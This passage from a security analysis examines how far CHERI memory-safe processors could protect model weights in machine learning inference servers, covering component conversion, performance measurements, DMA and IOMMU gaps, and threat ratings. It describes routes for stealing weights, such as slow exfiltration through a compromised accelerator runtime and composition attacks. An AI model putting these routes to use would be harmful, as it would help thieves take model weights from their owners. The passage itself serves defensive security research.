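- How often does it change?
- How much slowdown will its owner accept?

Only the vendor can convert a component whose source code is unavailable to others. Watson, Laurie and Richardson could not include proprietary programs such as Zoom and Skype in the trial port they describe in *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021).

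Open source code may stay legacy too, because an operator who patches a private copy must carry the patches forward to each new release. The desktop team had an older CHERI port of QML, the language that the Qt graphics toolkit uses to describe user interfaces. QML's runtime changed so much between Qt versions 5.10 and 5.15 that updating the port was almost like starting again. Machine learning frameworks also change quickly, and an operator who stays on an old version may be unable to run new models.

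The linker does not join code built for different ABIs, so one unconverted library normally keeps the whole process legacy, even if the other components could be converted. An inference worker, the process that runs the model, often contains the Python interpreter, the framework, a communication library and the vendor's accelerator runtime. If the vendor supplies the runtime only as an ordinary binary, the rest of the worker stays legacy too, unless the operator moves the runtime into another process or builds a wrapper around it.

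The table applies the tests to nine components. Nobody appears to have ported a complete server of this kind, so the entries are judgements based on ports of other software.

| Component | Who can recompile it | Generates code at run time | Pointer handling | Pace of change | Slowdown accepted | Likely ABI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and hypervisor | Operator or cloud provider | Some | Often as numbers | Fast | Small | Hybrid | Medium |
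| Accelerator kernel driver | Vendor, or operator if the source is open | No | Often as numbers | Fast | Small | Hybrid, like the kernel | Medium |
| Accelerator runtime and libraries | Often only the vendor | Yes, for the accelerator | Unknown where closed | Fast | Very small | Legacy | High |
| Collective-communication and network code | Operator | Rarely | Shares addresses with devices | Medium | Very small | Legacy | Medium |
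| Python interpreter | Operator | Not normally | Mixed | Medium | Moderate | Legacy in the worker | Medium |
| Machine learning framework and compiler | Operator | Yes | Mixed, with custom allocators | Very fast | Small | Legacy | High |
| Inference server | Operator | No | Mostly ordinary | Fast | Moderate | Pure-capability front end, legacy worker | Medium |
| Decryption and key service | Operator | No | Mostly ordinary | Slow | Large | Pure-capability | Fairly high |
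| Management controller | Hardware vendor | No | Low-level | Slow | Large | Legacy | High |

### Ordinary C and C++ programs

Watson, Laurie and Richardson's desktop port is good evidence that ordinary C and C++ code takes little work to convert. In three staff-months, they compiled about 6 million lines as pure-capability code, including the X11 window system, Qt and the KDE desktop. They changed 0.026% of the lines, or roughly 1,600. Converting the basic X11 libraries took about eight hours.

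Some faults took much more effort to find than to fix. For example, one X11 library enlarges a block of memory that contains pointers into itself. If the allocator moves the block, the library adds the distance of the move to each pointer. On CHERI, the result has the new address but the old block's bounds, so the program traps when it next uses the pointer. The fix is to derive each pointer from the new block. The compiler did not warn about this fault, and Watson and colleagues estimate that developers without CHERI experience would have needed significantly longer to debug it.

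The study has limits as a guide to servers. All three researchers had helped to develop CHERI, they tested the programs in an emulator, and they left out browsers and GPU drivers. But Gutstein (2022), in *Memory safety with CHERI capabilities*, gives similar figures for server programs, in a comparison with his own port of JavaScriptCore, the JavaScript engine in Apple's WebKit:

| Software | Lines changed | Share of the code |
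|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | 0 | 0% |
| nginx | 145 | 0.11% |
| PostgreSQL | 803 | 0.11% |
| JavaScriptCore, interpreter compiled through C++ | 547 | 0.12% |
| JavaScriptCore, with its simplest run-time compiler | 4,176 | 0.94% |
| FreeBSD kernel | 34,105 | 1.40% |
| FreeBSD C library | 3,199 | 1.51% |

The FreeBSD kernel count is about twice the one Li's team made in 2025, so these figures depend on which changes a researcher includes.

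The decryption and key service is the part of the server most likely to become pure-capability code. It is a small program that obtains a key, decrypts the weights and passes them on. The operator probably wrote it, it changes little, and a slower start-up does no harm. The main obstacle could be a closed-source library for the device that stores the keys.

The front end of an inference server resembles nginx. It accepts connections, checks requests and queues them, and it can run in a separate process from the worker. If it is written in C or C++, the operator could probably convert it without much trouble. A Rust front end would depend on experimental compilers. In *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*, Randal, Almatary and colleagues list two CHERI Rust compilers for Morello, developed by separate teams. They also note that building the container tools Docker and Podman would require a CHERI version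 of the Go language, so the software that deploys the server might stay legacy even if the server does not.

### Programs that generate code

A just-in-time (JIT) compiler translates parts of a program into machine code while the program runs. JavaScriptCore has an interpreter and three JIT compilers. Gutstein converted the interpreter and the simplest compiler, and left the two optimising compilers for later work.

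Porting a JIT compiler to CHERI takes more than recompilation. For example, when generated code needs to call a helper function on an ordinary Arm processor, the compiler writes the function's address into the instructions as a constant, and the code jumps there. On CHERI, an address built from a constant has no tag, so the jump would trap. Gutstein changed the compiler to place a valid capability next to the generated instructions, which then load it. Capabilities must be aligned to 16 bytes but instructions only to 4, so he also had to switch off an optimisation that moves blocks of code to save branches.

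After Gutstein fixed two existing bugs that the port exposed, the converted engine did as well as the ordinary version on a standard set of JavaScript tests. He did not measure its speed. Conversion protects the engine less than it protects an ordinary program, because the JIT compiler has direct access to the capability for the whole stack. An error in the compiler could therefore produce code that exceeds the bounds of an object on the stack. Gutstein concludes that straightforward further changes could bring the engine's protection up to the usual level.

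CPython, the standard Python interpreter, is probably easier to convert than a full JavaScript engine because it is mostly C code and, like JavaScriptCore's simplest configuration, does not normally generate machine code. Smaller interpreters already run on Morello. MicroPython, a version of Python for microcontrollers, was ported with few source changes, and a British defence trial ran a Python interpreter on the board without an operating system. The CheriBSD guide lists CPython among its hybrid packages.

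The larger obstacle is the compiled code that Python programs load. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025), a report on the defence trial, describes a team that could not install a Python package because it depended on NumPy and SciPy, numerical libraries that nobody had ported to CheriBSD. SciPy has long relied on Fortran code, which the CHERI compiler does not support. PyTorch, the most widely used machine learning framework, is larger than either library, and no pure-capability port of it appears to be public.

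Frameworks increasingly compile models before running them. Two common compilers, Triton and XLA, use the LLVM compiler toolkit to produce machine code. LLVM can generate pure-capability programs, but it does not yet run as one. Randal and colleagues expect the lack of a pure-capability LLVM just-in-time compiler to block the porting of much software. An operator could compile each model in advance on another machine, but would still need to convert the framework's own run-time code. The framework also changes quickly and shares a process with the accelerator runtime, so it fails several of the tests.

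### What conversion costs in speed

Operators would have a strong reason to avoid pure-capability code if it made inference much slower. *Sweet or Sour CHERI* (Sun, Singer and Wang, 2025) measured its performance on a Morello board running CheriBSD 25.03. One test used LLaMA.cpp, a C and C++ program for running language models, to process a 512-token prompt and generate 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model.

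They compiled each program for the hybrid, benchmark and pure-capability ABIs. Hybrid code here means ordinary Arm code with hardly any capabilities, so its running time is a good estimate of how long legacy code would take. The last column gives the share of the pure-capability version's load instructions that fetched a capability.

| Program | Hybrid | Benchmark ABI | Pure-capability | Change from hybrid to pure-capability | Loads that fetch a capability |
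|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA.cpp, text generation | 477.93 s | 483.79 s | 484.11 s | +1.3% | 0.18% |
| LLaMA.cpp, matrix multiplication | 126.31 s | 124.57 s | 124.61 s | −1.3% | 0.10% |
| SQLite database | 18.18 s | 28.24 s | 29.30 s | +61% | 49.74% |
| XML conversion | 53.59 s | 77.95 s | 109.07 s | +104% | 80.72% |
| QuickJS, a JavaScript engine | 22.51 s | Failed | 59.87 s | +166% | 56.98% |

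LLaMA.cpp lost little speed because it spends most of its time reading long arrays of weights in order. The weights are plain numbers and take the same space in every ABI. In SQLite and QuickJS, about half of all loads fetch pointers, which are twice as wide in pure-capability code and so fill the processor's caches sooner. The abstract gives the largest overhead as 1.65×, but according to the running times, QuickJS took 2.66 times as long as before.

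The LLaMA.cpp test used no accelerator, so its result applies to inference on the main processor. On a server with accelerators, the matrix arithmetic runs on chips that CHERI does not affect, while the main processor schedules requests, prepares batches and launches work on the accelerators. The code for these tasks uses many more pointers than matrix multiplication does, so it could slow down by more than 1.3%. But some of the delay would overlap with the accelerators' work, so the effect on the whole server could be smaller or larger than the test suggests.

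Some of the overhead measured on Morello also comes from flaws in the prototype. For XML conversion, the benchmark ABI removed more than half of the slowdown by avoiding the prototype's problem with branch prediction. Edge reports Codasip's claim that its newer X730 core has a performance overhead below 5%, but the article does not list the programs used to measure it.

Sun and colleagues also found that several standard benchmarks, including the compiler GCC, compiled as pure-capability code but then stopped with security exceptions, while the hybrid versions ran normally. In several programs, they replaced OpenMP, a common tool for dividing work among processor cores, with hand-written threading code. Many numerical libraries use OpenMP, so an operator would probably have to do the same in a machine learning framework.

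### The kernel, the hypervisor and the network

The kernel's source code is available, but much of it stores pointers in the integer type `unsigned long`, which cannot hold a capability. Morello Linux, which the Morello Project's *CHERI OS-feature matrix* describes as an experimental fork, has a hybrid kernel.

Newer work shows that full conversion is possible. In August 2025, according to Edge, developers at Codasip got version 6.16 of the Linux kernel running with every pointer as a capability. They started from the hybrid Morello kernel, then wrote a clean version for RISC-V. Networking and PCIe, the connection that most accelerators use, already worked. Carl Shaw of Codasip said the team was aiming for basic functionality before advanced security. The kernel did not yet pass all the Linux Test Project's tests, and its programs used a small C library instead of the usual glibc.

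A server also needs other kernel features, such as eBPF, which lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel, often to filter network traffic. The compiler for this code does not support capabilities, and existing eBPF binaries would have to keep working. Randal and colleagues class a CHERI Linux distribution for servers as a research task, and they say nobody has yet added CHERI support to UEFI, the firmware that starts most servers. Early server deployments would therefore probably use a hybrid kernel. This judgement could change within a few years, because the remaining work does not depend on a closed vendor.

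The hypervisor will probably stay legacy if the kernel does, because KVM is part of Linux. Randal and colleagues report that developers have not yet considered a CHERI version of KVM for RISC-V. An operator who rents machines would also have to accept whichever hypervisor the cloud provider runs.

Large models usually run on several accelerators, which exchange partial results through a collective-communication library. Between machines, this library often uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes memory without the main processor. Randal and colleagues want a careful analysis of how RDMA affects capability tags. Transferring weights should not cause a problem, because they contain no capabilities. But a card that overwrites a structure containing pointers could leave the software with pointers it cannot use.

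Network code can be converted, as the Morello port of DPDK and F-Stack showed. The communication library would probably still stay legacy, if only because it calls the accelerator runtime directly and has to use the same ABI.

### The accelerator's software

As of 2025, accelerator vendors publish the source of some of their software and keep the rest closed. NVIDIA has published the source of its Linux kernel modules since 2022, and its communication library NCCL is also open, but the CUDA driver library and major mathematical libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN come only as binaries. AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux, and its ROCm runtime and most of the libraries built on it are open. Both companies distribute most of their accelerator firmware as binaries. A vendor can change what it publishes with any release.

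Developers can port an open-source kernel driver to pure-capability code along with the kernel. The driver runs in the kernel's address space and shares structures full of pointers with it, so both have to use the same pointer size. The accelerator would not work under a pure-capability kernel until the driver was converted, so an unconverted driver could force the operator to keep the whole kernel hybrid.

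Morello's GPU suggests that developers can convert an open accelerator stack to pure-capability code. The 2021 desktop study had no usable GPU driver and sent its display over the network. The installer now offers a pure-capability KDE desktop that uses the GPU, according to CheriBSD's *CheriABI desktop environment (experimental)*. The user-space part of the graphics driver is presumably pure-capability code too, because it has to link with the desktop's programs. But Morello's GPU is a small graphics chip on a research board, and the software for a data-centre accelerator is far larger.

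A closed runtime is the component most likely to remain legacy. Its vendor would have to build, test and support a second version for processors that almost no customer owns. Operators cannot convert the runtime themselves or tell from the binary how much work the conversion would take. With ROCm, an operator could at least attempt the conversion, but would have to repeat it as AMD updates the software.

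The management controller is a separate small computer on the server's mainboard, which administrators use to restart the machine, update its firmware and monitor its hardware. It runs its own software on its own processor, so it would stay legacy even if the main processor supported CHERI, unless the hardware vendor chose a different chip for it. Microsoft has developed a suitable CHERI variant for small embedded devices, called CHERIoT, but a vendor has little reason to redesign the controller unless a customer asks.

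### What defence teams found difficult

Counts of changed lines leave out much of the work of a port. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory gave Morello boards to 15 teams from industry and universities for up to 12 months. Each team chose software relevant to defence and reported on its experience, and Faily grouped the obstacles into six classes:

| Obstacle | Example from the trial |
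|---|---|
| Dependencies | Maintainers of an open-source project were busy with a redesign and had little interest in CHERI |
| Scarce knowledge | Instructions were out of date or scattered across several sites |
| Missing tools | A debugger could not link a crash inside a compartment to the source code |
| Performance | One widely used library for remote calls at times lost 35% of its throughput |
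| Unstable platform | Some CheriBSD drivers crashed the kernel |
| Technical debt | A build tool inferred from the pointer size whether a machine was 32-bit or 64-bit, and failed on 128-bit pointers |

The teams also confirmed that the edits can be small. One team converted a library of 216,650 lines by changing 39 lines and adding ten for the build tools. But Faily warns that finding the affected code sometimes took a long time, which a count of changed lines does not measure.

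Some teams reported slower machine learning inference, which seems to conflict with the LLaMA.cpp result. The report does not name the programs or give the size of the slowdown, and Faily could not separate the effects of CHERI from those of the Morello chip or mistakes in the ports. The LLaMA.cpp measurement is more reliable for that program, but the trial is a reason not to assume that every inference program will behave the same way.

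Morello was an experimental board, and some of the faults have probably been fixed since. The dependence on outside projects would remain even on better hardware. A machine learning server combines software from many such projects, so its operator would probably run into this problem more often than a team that ported a single library.

### Could the legacy part shrink?

This forecast may be too pessimistic, because most of the server's software is open source, including Linux, CPython, PyTorch and the main communication libraries. Ports can also take less work over time if projects accept the changes, because the next operator does not have to make them again. Watson and colleagues sent general corrections, such as better pointer types, back to the projects they had ported, and maintainers had accepted many of them by the time of their report. CHERI support was also starting to enter the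 main version of LLVM in 2025.

Large buyers could get the closed-source parts ported. A few companies buy a large share of the world's accelerators, and one of them could require a pure-capability runtime in a contract. The vendor could supply it as a binary without publishing the source. Some buyers, including Google and Amazon, also design their own accelerators and control the software for them, so they would not need an outside vendor's consent to port it.

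Before this can happen, someone has to make a CHERI server processor. Faily describes a deadlock in which software companies want evidence that conversion will pay, and hardware companies want evidence of a market. A buyer large enough to commission both the processor and the software could break the deadlock, but none appears to have announced plans to do so. Other operators will probably have legacy workers in their first CHERI servers.

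A pure-capability accelerator runtime would remove the constraint that keeps the rest of the worker legacy. The operator could then convert the interpreter, the communication library and the framework as each became ready, and switch the whole worker to the new ABI at once.

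## Following the weights through a partly converted server

The converted part of a CHERI server has to hand the model to a legacy accelerator runtime until someone builds a pure-capability one. Suppose a Linux server loads a model with one trillion parameters of one byte each, or about 931 GiB, and spreads it across several accelerators. Nobody appears to have traced weights through a CHERI server, so the path below is an inference from the documentation of current accelerators and the forecast of which parts would stay legacy.

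### One load, step by step

| Step | What can read the plaintext | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file in storage | Nothing without the key | Encryption |
| Decryption | The decryption service, the kernel and any hypervisor | Page tables between processes, capability bounds inside a converted service |
| Host memory | Every process that maps the copy, the kernel, any hypervisor, and devices with access to those pages | Page tables, capability bounds in converted code, the IOMMU for devices |
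| Staging buffer | The code that fills it, the accelerator runtime, the kernel and its drivers, any hypervisor, the accelerator | Page tables or a narrow DDC for the runtime, the IOMMU for the accelerator |
| Transfer to the accelerator | The accelerator and any hardware on the connection | The IOMMU, and link encryption if the machine has it |
| Accelerator memory | The accelerator's firmware and programs, the runtime and driver through copy commands, other devices with direct access | The accelerator's own memory protection and its driver |
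| Links to other accelerators | The receiving accelerators and any switches or network cards between them | Link encryption, if the machine has it |

A thief who copies the encrypted file cannot read the weights without the key, but one who also steals the 32-byte key can decrypt the whole model. The decryption service has that key, so it needs protection even if it holds only a small piece of the model at a time.

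The accelerator fetches the weights from the staging buffer by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory itself while the main processor does other work. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026) describes the usual sequence for a DMA transfer:

1. A program gives a communication library the address and length of the data.
2. If the memory is not ready for a transfer, the library passes the address and length to the device's kernel driver.
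3. The driver asks the kernel to translate the address range into a list of physical pages and to pin them, which keeps them in place.
4. The driver programs the device's DMA engine with the list.
5. The library starts the transfer, and eventually unpins the memory.

CHERI's protection ends at the fourth step. A converted program could give the driver a capability with exact bounds, and the kernel could check it before pinning any memory. But the device receives only page addresses, which have no tag, bounds or permissions.

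While the model runs, the runtime can normally make the accelerator copy data back to host memory. An attacker who takes over the runtime after the weights have loaded can therefore still retrieve them.

Other devices may also be able to reach the weights. GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card or storage adapter read and write GPU memory directly, through a window of addresses that the GPU exposes over PCI Express. The main processor executes no load or store for these transfers, so it performs no capability check.

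Accelerators also exchange data with one another. According to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)* (2024), its Instinct accelerators do this over their own XGMI links rather than PCI Express. The host's IOMMU therefore presumably does not check those transfers. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for encryption on the connections between accelerators.

### Why devices are a gap

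According to *Position Paper* (Markettos, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020), a device without CHERI support that shares memory with a CHERI processor can read a stored capability, but it receives only the data and not the tag. If the device writes over a capability, the memory system should clear the tag. This stops the device from forging capabilities but does not protect the data they point to, because the device can put any integer address in its own memory requests.

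A converted loader holds a capability with exact bounds around the 8 GiB of weights at 0x4000000000 from the earlier examples, and no other code on the processor has one. If a network card requests the physical pages that contain the weights, the loader's bounds don't affect whether the request is allowed. Cheng (2026) labels this route "bypasses CHERI" in a diagram in *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization*.

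An attacker can compromise a device already in the machine instead of plugging in a malicious one. Markettos and colleagues cite an iPhone attack in which bad packets sent over the air compromised the Wi-Fi controller's firmware. The attacker then used the controller to attack the main processor. They also cite compromises of network cards and management controllers, and a machine learning server has both.

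The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is the usual defence. It translates and checks each device's memory requests using a page table, much as the MMU does for programs. The kernel fills in that table, so any bug that lets an attacker change it can give a device access to host memory.

*De/centralized capabilities for DMA protection* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2025) points out that the IOMMU works in pages of 4 KiB or more. This matters little for a large staging buffer. A 1 GiB buffer that starts on a page boundary fills exactly 262,144 pages of 4 KiB, so the device gets access to nothing else. Small secrets are at more risk. If the allocator puts the 32-byte decryption key in the same page as a network buffer, the network card can read the key.

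Devices may also keep their access longer than they need it. The IOMMU caches its translations, and Markettos and colleagues warn that removing one is slow, so systems often do it after the program has moved on. Software also delays the removal on purpose. NVIDIA says pinning GPU memory can take milliseconds and recommends keeping it pinned after a transfer in case the program needs it again. Communication software often does the same with host memory. While a staging buffer stays pinned, the device can access whatever the server puts in it next.

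The IOMMU may not restrict the accelerator at all. AMD recommends passthrough mode for Instinct accelerators, citing compatibility with other vendors' drivers. In this mode the IOMMU still handles interrupts but does not remap memory requests, and all devices share one address space for system memory. A compromised accelerator in such a server could presumably read any plaintext in host memory.

Sources also differ on whether the IOMMU is on by default. AMD says that it is and describes how to change this on the Linux command line, while Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) says that BIOS settings disable it by default. Both can be true because the firmware and the kernel have separate settings, so an operator has to check both.

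Schneier on Security describes an attack in which researchers used Rowhammer on a GPU's own memory to gain read and write access to all of the main processor's memory. That attack required the IOMMU to be off. According to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*, a related attack worked even with the IOMMU on, by exploiting memory safety bugs in NVIDIA's driver to get from the GPU to the host.

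A pure-capability driver might have trapped some of those accesses, although nobody seems to have tried it. The same researchers, quoted in Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*, reported that they also leaked language model weights from GPU memory, which CHERI could not have helped prevent. At least one of the 2026 attacks ran on an RTX A6000, a workstation card, so the results may not carry over to the accelerators in a large server.

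### Could capabilities reach the devices?

A chip designer could put a capability check between the accelerator and host memory. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a component, the CapChecker. The processor sends it the capabilities for one accelerator task, and it stores them in a 256-entry table that the accelerator cannot reach. For each memory request, the CapChecker looks up the capability for that task and buffer, and forwards the request only if the address and permissions match. The accelerator needs no changes. On programmable hardware, the check made a set of benchmarks 1.4% slower on average.

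The protection is weaker if all of an accelerator's requests arrive through a single port, because the CapChecker cannot identify the buffer each request is for. In that case, the prototype marks the buffer in the top eight bits of the address. An attacker who can change addresses inside the accelerator could also change those bits and reach another buffer belonging to the same task.

Cheng and colleagues exclude GPUs and TPUs (Google's machine learning chips) because these manage memory in more complicated ways. They argue that the design still suits accelerators such as those of Cerebras, which leave memory allocation to the main processor. They also assume that the kernel and the driver can be trusted. *All-Caps!* (Stark, Markettos and Moore, 2026) presents work on extending capabilities across a whole chip, but data centre operators cannot buy such a system.

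Even a perfect CapChecker has to let the accelerator read the staging buffer, because the accelerator cannot run the model otherwise. The CapChecker would keep a compromised accelerator from accessing the decryption key and other data in host memory, but the weights would still be in the accelerator's own memory.

### CAPIO and direct device access

Programs often control fast devices by writing to registers that the kernel has mapped into their address space. If a confined runtime can write to the register that holds the device's DMA address, it can make the device copy memory from outside the runtime's bounds into a buffer inside them, and then read the copy. Only the IOMMU can block that copy.

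CAPIO, the Morello system that Doku and colleagues described in December 2025, limits which device registers a program can use. A page table cannot do this, because harmless and dangerous registers often share a page. The kernel part of the driver lists each register the program needs, with its position, size and permissions. A kernel module then returns one capability for each register, often covering just four bytes.

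The team tested this with an Intel gigabit network card that was never designed for programs to access directly. The driver program received a capability for the card's control register and tried to write to the interrupt mask register, 208 bytes later in the same page. The processor trapped the write, and the program had no other valid way to reach the mask register because it had received no capability for it.

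DMA addresses needed a second measure, because the card reads them from descriptors in main memory. Each descriptor holds the physical address of a packet buffer and some flags. CAPIO gives the program access to the flags but not the address. The kernel fills in the addresses in advance, and the program copies its packets into those buffers. To use a different buffer, the program has to call the kernel, which checks the tag of the program's capability before translating the address.

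CAPIO required changing about 50 lines in CheriBSD, plus roughly 2,900 lines for the new kernel module, interface and two parts of the driver. The data store Memcached answered faster on CAPIO than through the kernel. For small packets, latency fell from 235 to 162 microseconds, a cut of 31%, although the paper reports 46%.

Several things separate this from a machine learning server:

- The kernel has to be pure-capability code, and CAPIO trusts it completely.
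- A vendor's legacy runtime could not use it unchanged.
- Doku and colleagues assume that the device follows its specification, and exclude malicious devices, physical attacks and side channels.
- They leave to future work the devices that need new DMA addresses all the time, such as fast storage drives. They suggest giving each program its own IOMMU region for this.

An accelerator is probably like those drives, because its runtime constantly queues commands that contain addresses. But a staging buffer at a fixed address would suit CAPIO's method quite well. The kernel could set the buffer's address once, and the runtime could then start transfers only from that buffer. This would close the route through the device to the rest of host memory, but it would not protect the weights that pass through the buffer.

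### A trillion bytes through a 1 GiB window

Suppose the operator confines the legacy runtime to a bounded region that contains its own memory and a 1 GiB staging buffer. The server writes the first gibibyte of plaintext weights into the buffer, and the runtime has the accelerator fetch them. The server then overwrites the buffer with the next gibibyte, and the process repeats until all the weights are loaded. The weights take up 10¹² bytes, or about 931.3 GiB, so the load takes 931 complete fills and one partial fill of about 330 MiB.

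The buffer never holds more than 0.11% of the model, but an attacker who controls the runtime can read each fill as it arrives. These reads all lie inside the DDC's bounds, so the processor never raises an exception, and the attacker can collect every weight by the last fill.

A smaller buffer would not change this. Loading the weights through a 1 MiB buffer would fill it about 953,675 times, and the attacker would read the contents each time. Lending the runtime one tensor at a time, through a capability argument of the kind Kressel and colleagues used, would not help either, because the runtime eventually needs every tensor. A small buffer helps only against an attacker who can exploit a bug for just a single bad read.

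The region can't hold all 931 GiB of weights, so to copy them during the load, the attacker has to move each fill out before the next one arrives. At 50 gigabytes per second, the whole load takes 20 seconds, and few outgoing connections could keep up with that unnoticed. But the attacker can wait until the load is over, tell the accelerator to copy the weights back into the buffer a little at a time, and send them out slowly. At one megabyte per second, this takes eleven and a half days.

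A limit on outgoing traffic therefore protects the weights better here than a limit on memory. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical bandwidth limit around the systems that can access the weights, so that a thief cannot get them out even if the other defences fail. The limit would have to be far below a megabyte per second to protect a model of this size for long. At one kilobyte per second, the theft would take almost 32 years.

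The runtime may not need to read the buffer, since the accelerator fetches the weights and the runtime only has to supply their location. The operator could leave the staging buffer out of the runtime's DDC and give the runtime a token that a trusted driver would exchange for the buffer's real address. This design is better and would stop the runtime from reading the fills directly, provided the runtime does not have to convert or rearrange the weights on the way.

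The protection fails if the runtime can still order the accelerator to copy weights back into a buffer that the runtime may read. Such a theft uses only commands that the runtime also uses legitimately, such as returning the results of a calculation. Thiergart and colleagues call the general problem a composition attack, in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations to get data out, and say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent it. A driver could refuse to copy from the pages that hold the weights, but the attacker could first run a small program on the accelerator to move them to other pages. Stopping that requires checking what the accelerator's programs do, which the bounds on the main processor cannot do.

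### Four arrangements against six threats

The choice of arrangement still matters for attacks that begin elsewhere in the server. Four are worth comparing:

- All legacy: one process parses requests, decrypts the weights and runs the accelerator runtime. Its DDC is unrestricted.
- Separate process: a pure-capability server parses requests and decrypts the weights, and the legacy runtime has its own process. The two share the staging buffer.
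- Bounded region: the runtime stays in the server's process, with a narrow DDC and PCC that cover its own memory and the staging buffer.
- Separate process with a converted kernel: as for the separate process, but the kernel and its accelerator driver are pure-capability code.

The kernel makes little use of capabilities in the first of these and is hybrid in the second and third. The IOMMU is on and lets each device access only the pages it needs, which is stricter than on many servers.

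The ratings below are original analysis, not test results, because nobody appears to have built these four servers. "Exposed" means that an attacker who successfully carries out the threat in that row can probably read all the weights.

| Threat | All legacy | Separate process | Bounded region | Separate process, converted kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in request parsing | Exposed | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked | Mostly blocked |
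| Bug in the runtime | Exposed | Exposed, but the key is safer | Exposed, and the key depends on the wrapper | Exposed, but the key is safer |
| Malicious dependency | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| Kernel bug | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Partly blocked |
| Hostile device firmware | Exposed through the accelerator | Exposed through the accelerator | Exposed through the accelerator | Exposed through the accelerator |
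| Rogue administrator | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

**Request parsing** is where CHERI helps most. In the all-legacy server, one bad read in the parser can return whatever plaintext is in host memory, and an attacker who takes over the process can use the runtime to fetch the rest from the accelerators. In a pure-capability parser, the same read traps. The rating is "mostly" because a stale pointer may still work until the next revocation sweep, and some bugs involve no invalid access. An operator could get part of this benefit on an ordinary processor by moving the parser into a process that never maps the weights, though CHERI would still make that process harder to take over.

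**A bug in the runtime** exposes the weights in every arrangement, for the reasons given in the staging-buffer example. Requests can reach such a bug because they affect the contents and sizes of the arrays the runtime handles. The arrangements differ in how well they protect the decryption key. When the key is kept in a separate process, the runtime's page table has no entry for it. If the attacker asks the accelerator's driver to pin the key's address, the kernel looks up that address in the runtime's process and finds other memory or nothing.

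A runtime confined to a bounded region still shares the server's page table. If it passes the key's address to the driver, the driver could make the key available to the accelerator, even though the runtime's own loads from that address trap. The wrapper has to intercept each request to the driver and compare every address with the region's bounds, including addresses inside the vendor's data structures, whose layout the operator may not know. For a closed runtime, a separate process is probably safer.

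Running the runtime in a separate legacy process also requires someone to write a layer that forwards calls from the framework, which calls the runtime constantly. The operator may instead move the framework and the Python interpreter into the legacy process. The "bug in the runtime" row then covers bugs in any of that software, which is most of the server's code.

**A malicious dependency**, such as a library that someone tampered with before the operator installed it, can read every fill if it belongs to the runtime. If it belongs to the pure-capability server, it can obtain wide capabilities through ordinary calls, as the hostile library in the CheriBSD tests did. For now, the operator would have to contain it in a separate process without access to the weights, which works equally well on an ordinary processor. A library that handles the weights as part of its normal work remains dangerous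 in any arrangement.

**A kernel bug** gets past both the process boundary and the bounded region's DDC, because a hybrid kernel's integer pointers can reach every process's memory. Only a converted kernel limits this, and only in part. Li and colleagues estimate that a converted kernel without revocation would block only about a third of known vulnerabilities. An attacker would look for one among the rest. The rating also assumes that the accelerator's driver is converted. GPUBreach shows that attackers can exploit bugs in that driver effectively, so a converted kernel that leaves it unconverted would protect the weights much less.

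**Hostile firmware** in the accelerator can read the weights directly from the accelerator's memory, and protections on the main processor can't prevent this. Firmware in a network card or storage drive is easier to contain, because the IOMMU can keep these devices out of the staging buffer. If the IOMMU is in passthrough mode, the firmware could still read the buffer, and if the device has direct access to the accelerator's memory, it might not need to. The converted kernel helps a little, because if a device attacks its driver with a malformed message, an overflow in the driver is likely to trap.

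**A rogue administrator** can attach a debugger to the server, load a kernel module or turn off the IOMMU at the next restart. In the bounded region, the administrator can also replace the start-up code with a version that sets a wider DDC. The processor would enforce the new bounds as strictly as the old ones, because CHERI cannot distinguish an honest administrator's configuration from a malicious one. Thiergart and colleagues rely on other measures against insiders, including two-person approval for critical operations and a rule that systems with access to the weights run only signed code.

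## Does partial adoption protect the weights?

Converting the request parser blocks most attacks that start there, which is an argument for partial adoption. However, a bug in the legacy accelerator runtime exposes the weights in all four server designs compared above, which is a reason to be sceptical of it. Both arguments are reconstructions, since nobody appears to have published either in full.

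### The case for

The advocate's argument runs as follows:

1. Many intrusions need a memory error in a component that outsiders can reach.
2. Pure-capability code stops a large share of these errors.
3. An operator can convert the components that outsiders can reach before the rest.
4. Partial adoption therefore removes real routes to the weights.

The evidence supports premise 1 if "many" does not mean "most". WannaCry and the libwebp attack both began with a memory error. But the familiar 70% figure is the share of vulnerabilities fixed by Microsoft that are memory errors, not the share of intrusions that exploit them. RAND cites a Google report in which weak passwords account for nearly half of security incidents on Google Cloud customers' accounts. The attacker who broke into Uber in 2022 needed only targeted phishing messages.

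Of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists, only about six directly exploit software flaws that could be memory errors. Four are ways of running unauthorised code, and the other two exploit flaws in access control software and in machine learning software. Many attacks on machine learning software involve no memory error. In December 2022, for example, someone replaced a component of a pre-release version of PyTorch with a malicious package that stole data from the machines that installed it. However, a count of methods doesn't show how often attackers use each one, and the advocate needs only some methods to depend on memory errors.

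For premise 2, estimates for kernels range from about a third to three-fifths of known vulnerabilities, depending on revocation. An advocate can add that CHERI also works against zero-days, which are flaws that no defender knows about. According to RAND, the median zero-day stays hidden from outsiders for five years after an exploit developer finds it. Patching cannot help during those years, but a converted image decoder would have stopped the libwebp overflow even before defenders knew about it.

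The share of flaws that conversion blocks overstates the share of attackers it stops, because attackers choose their bugs. If conversion blocks 60% of the flaws in a parser, a patient attacker looks for one of the other 40%. However, that search takes time or money. RAND puts the market price of a single zero-day at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. A failed attempt against converted code also tends to end in a trap, which gives the operator a record to investigate. An attacker who reuses a valuable exploit on many targets risks losing it this way, but only if operators investigate such crashes, and many servers simply restart the process.

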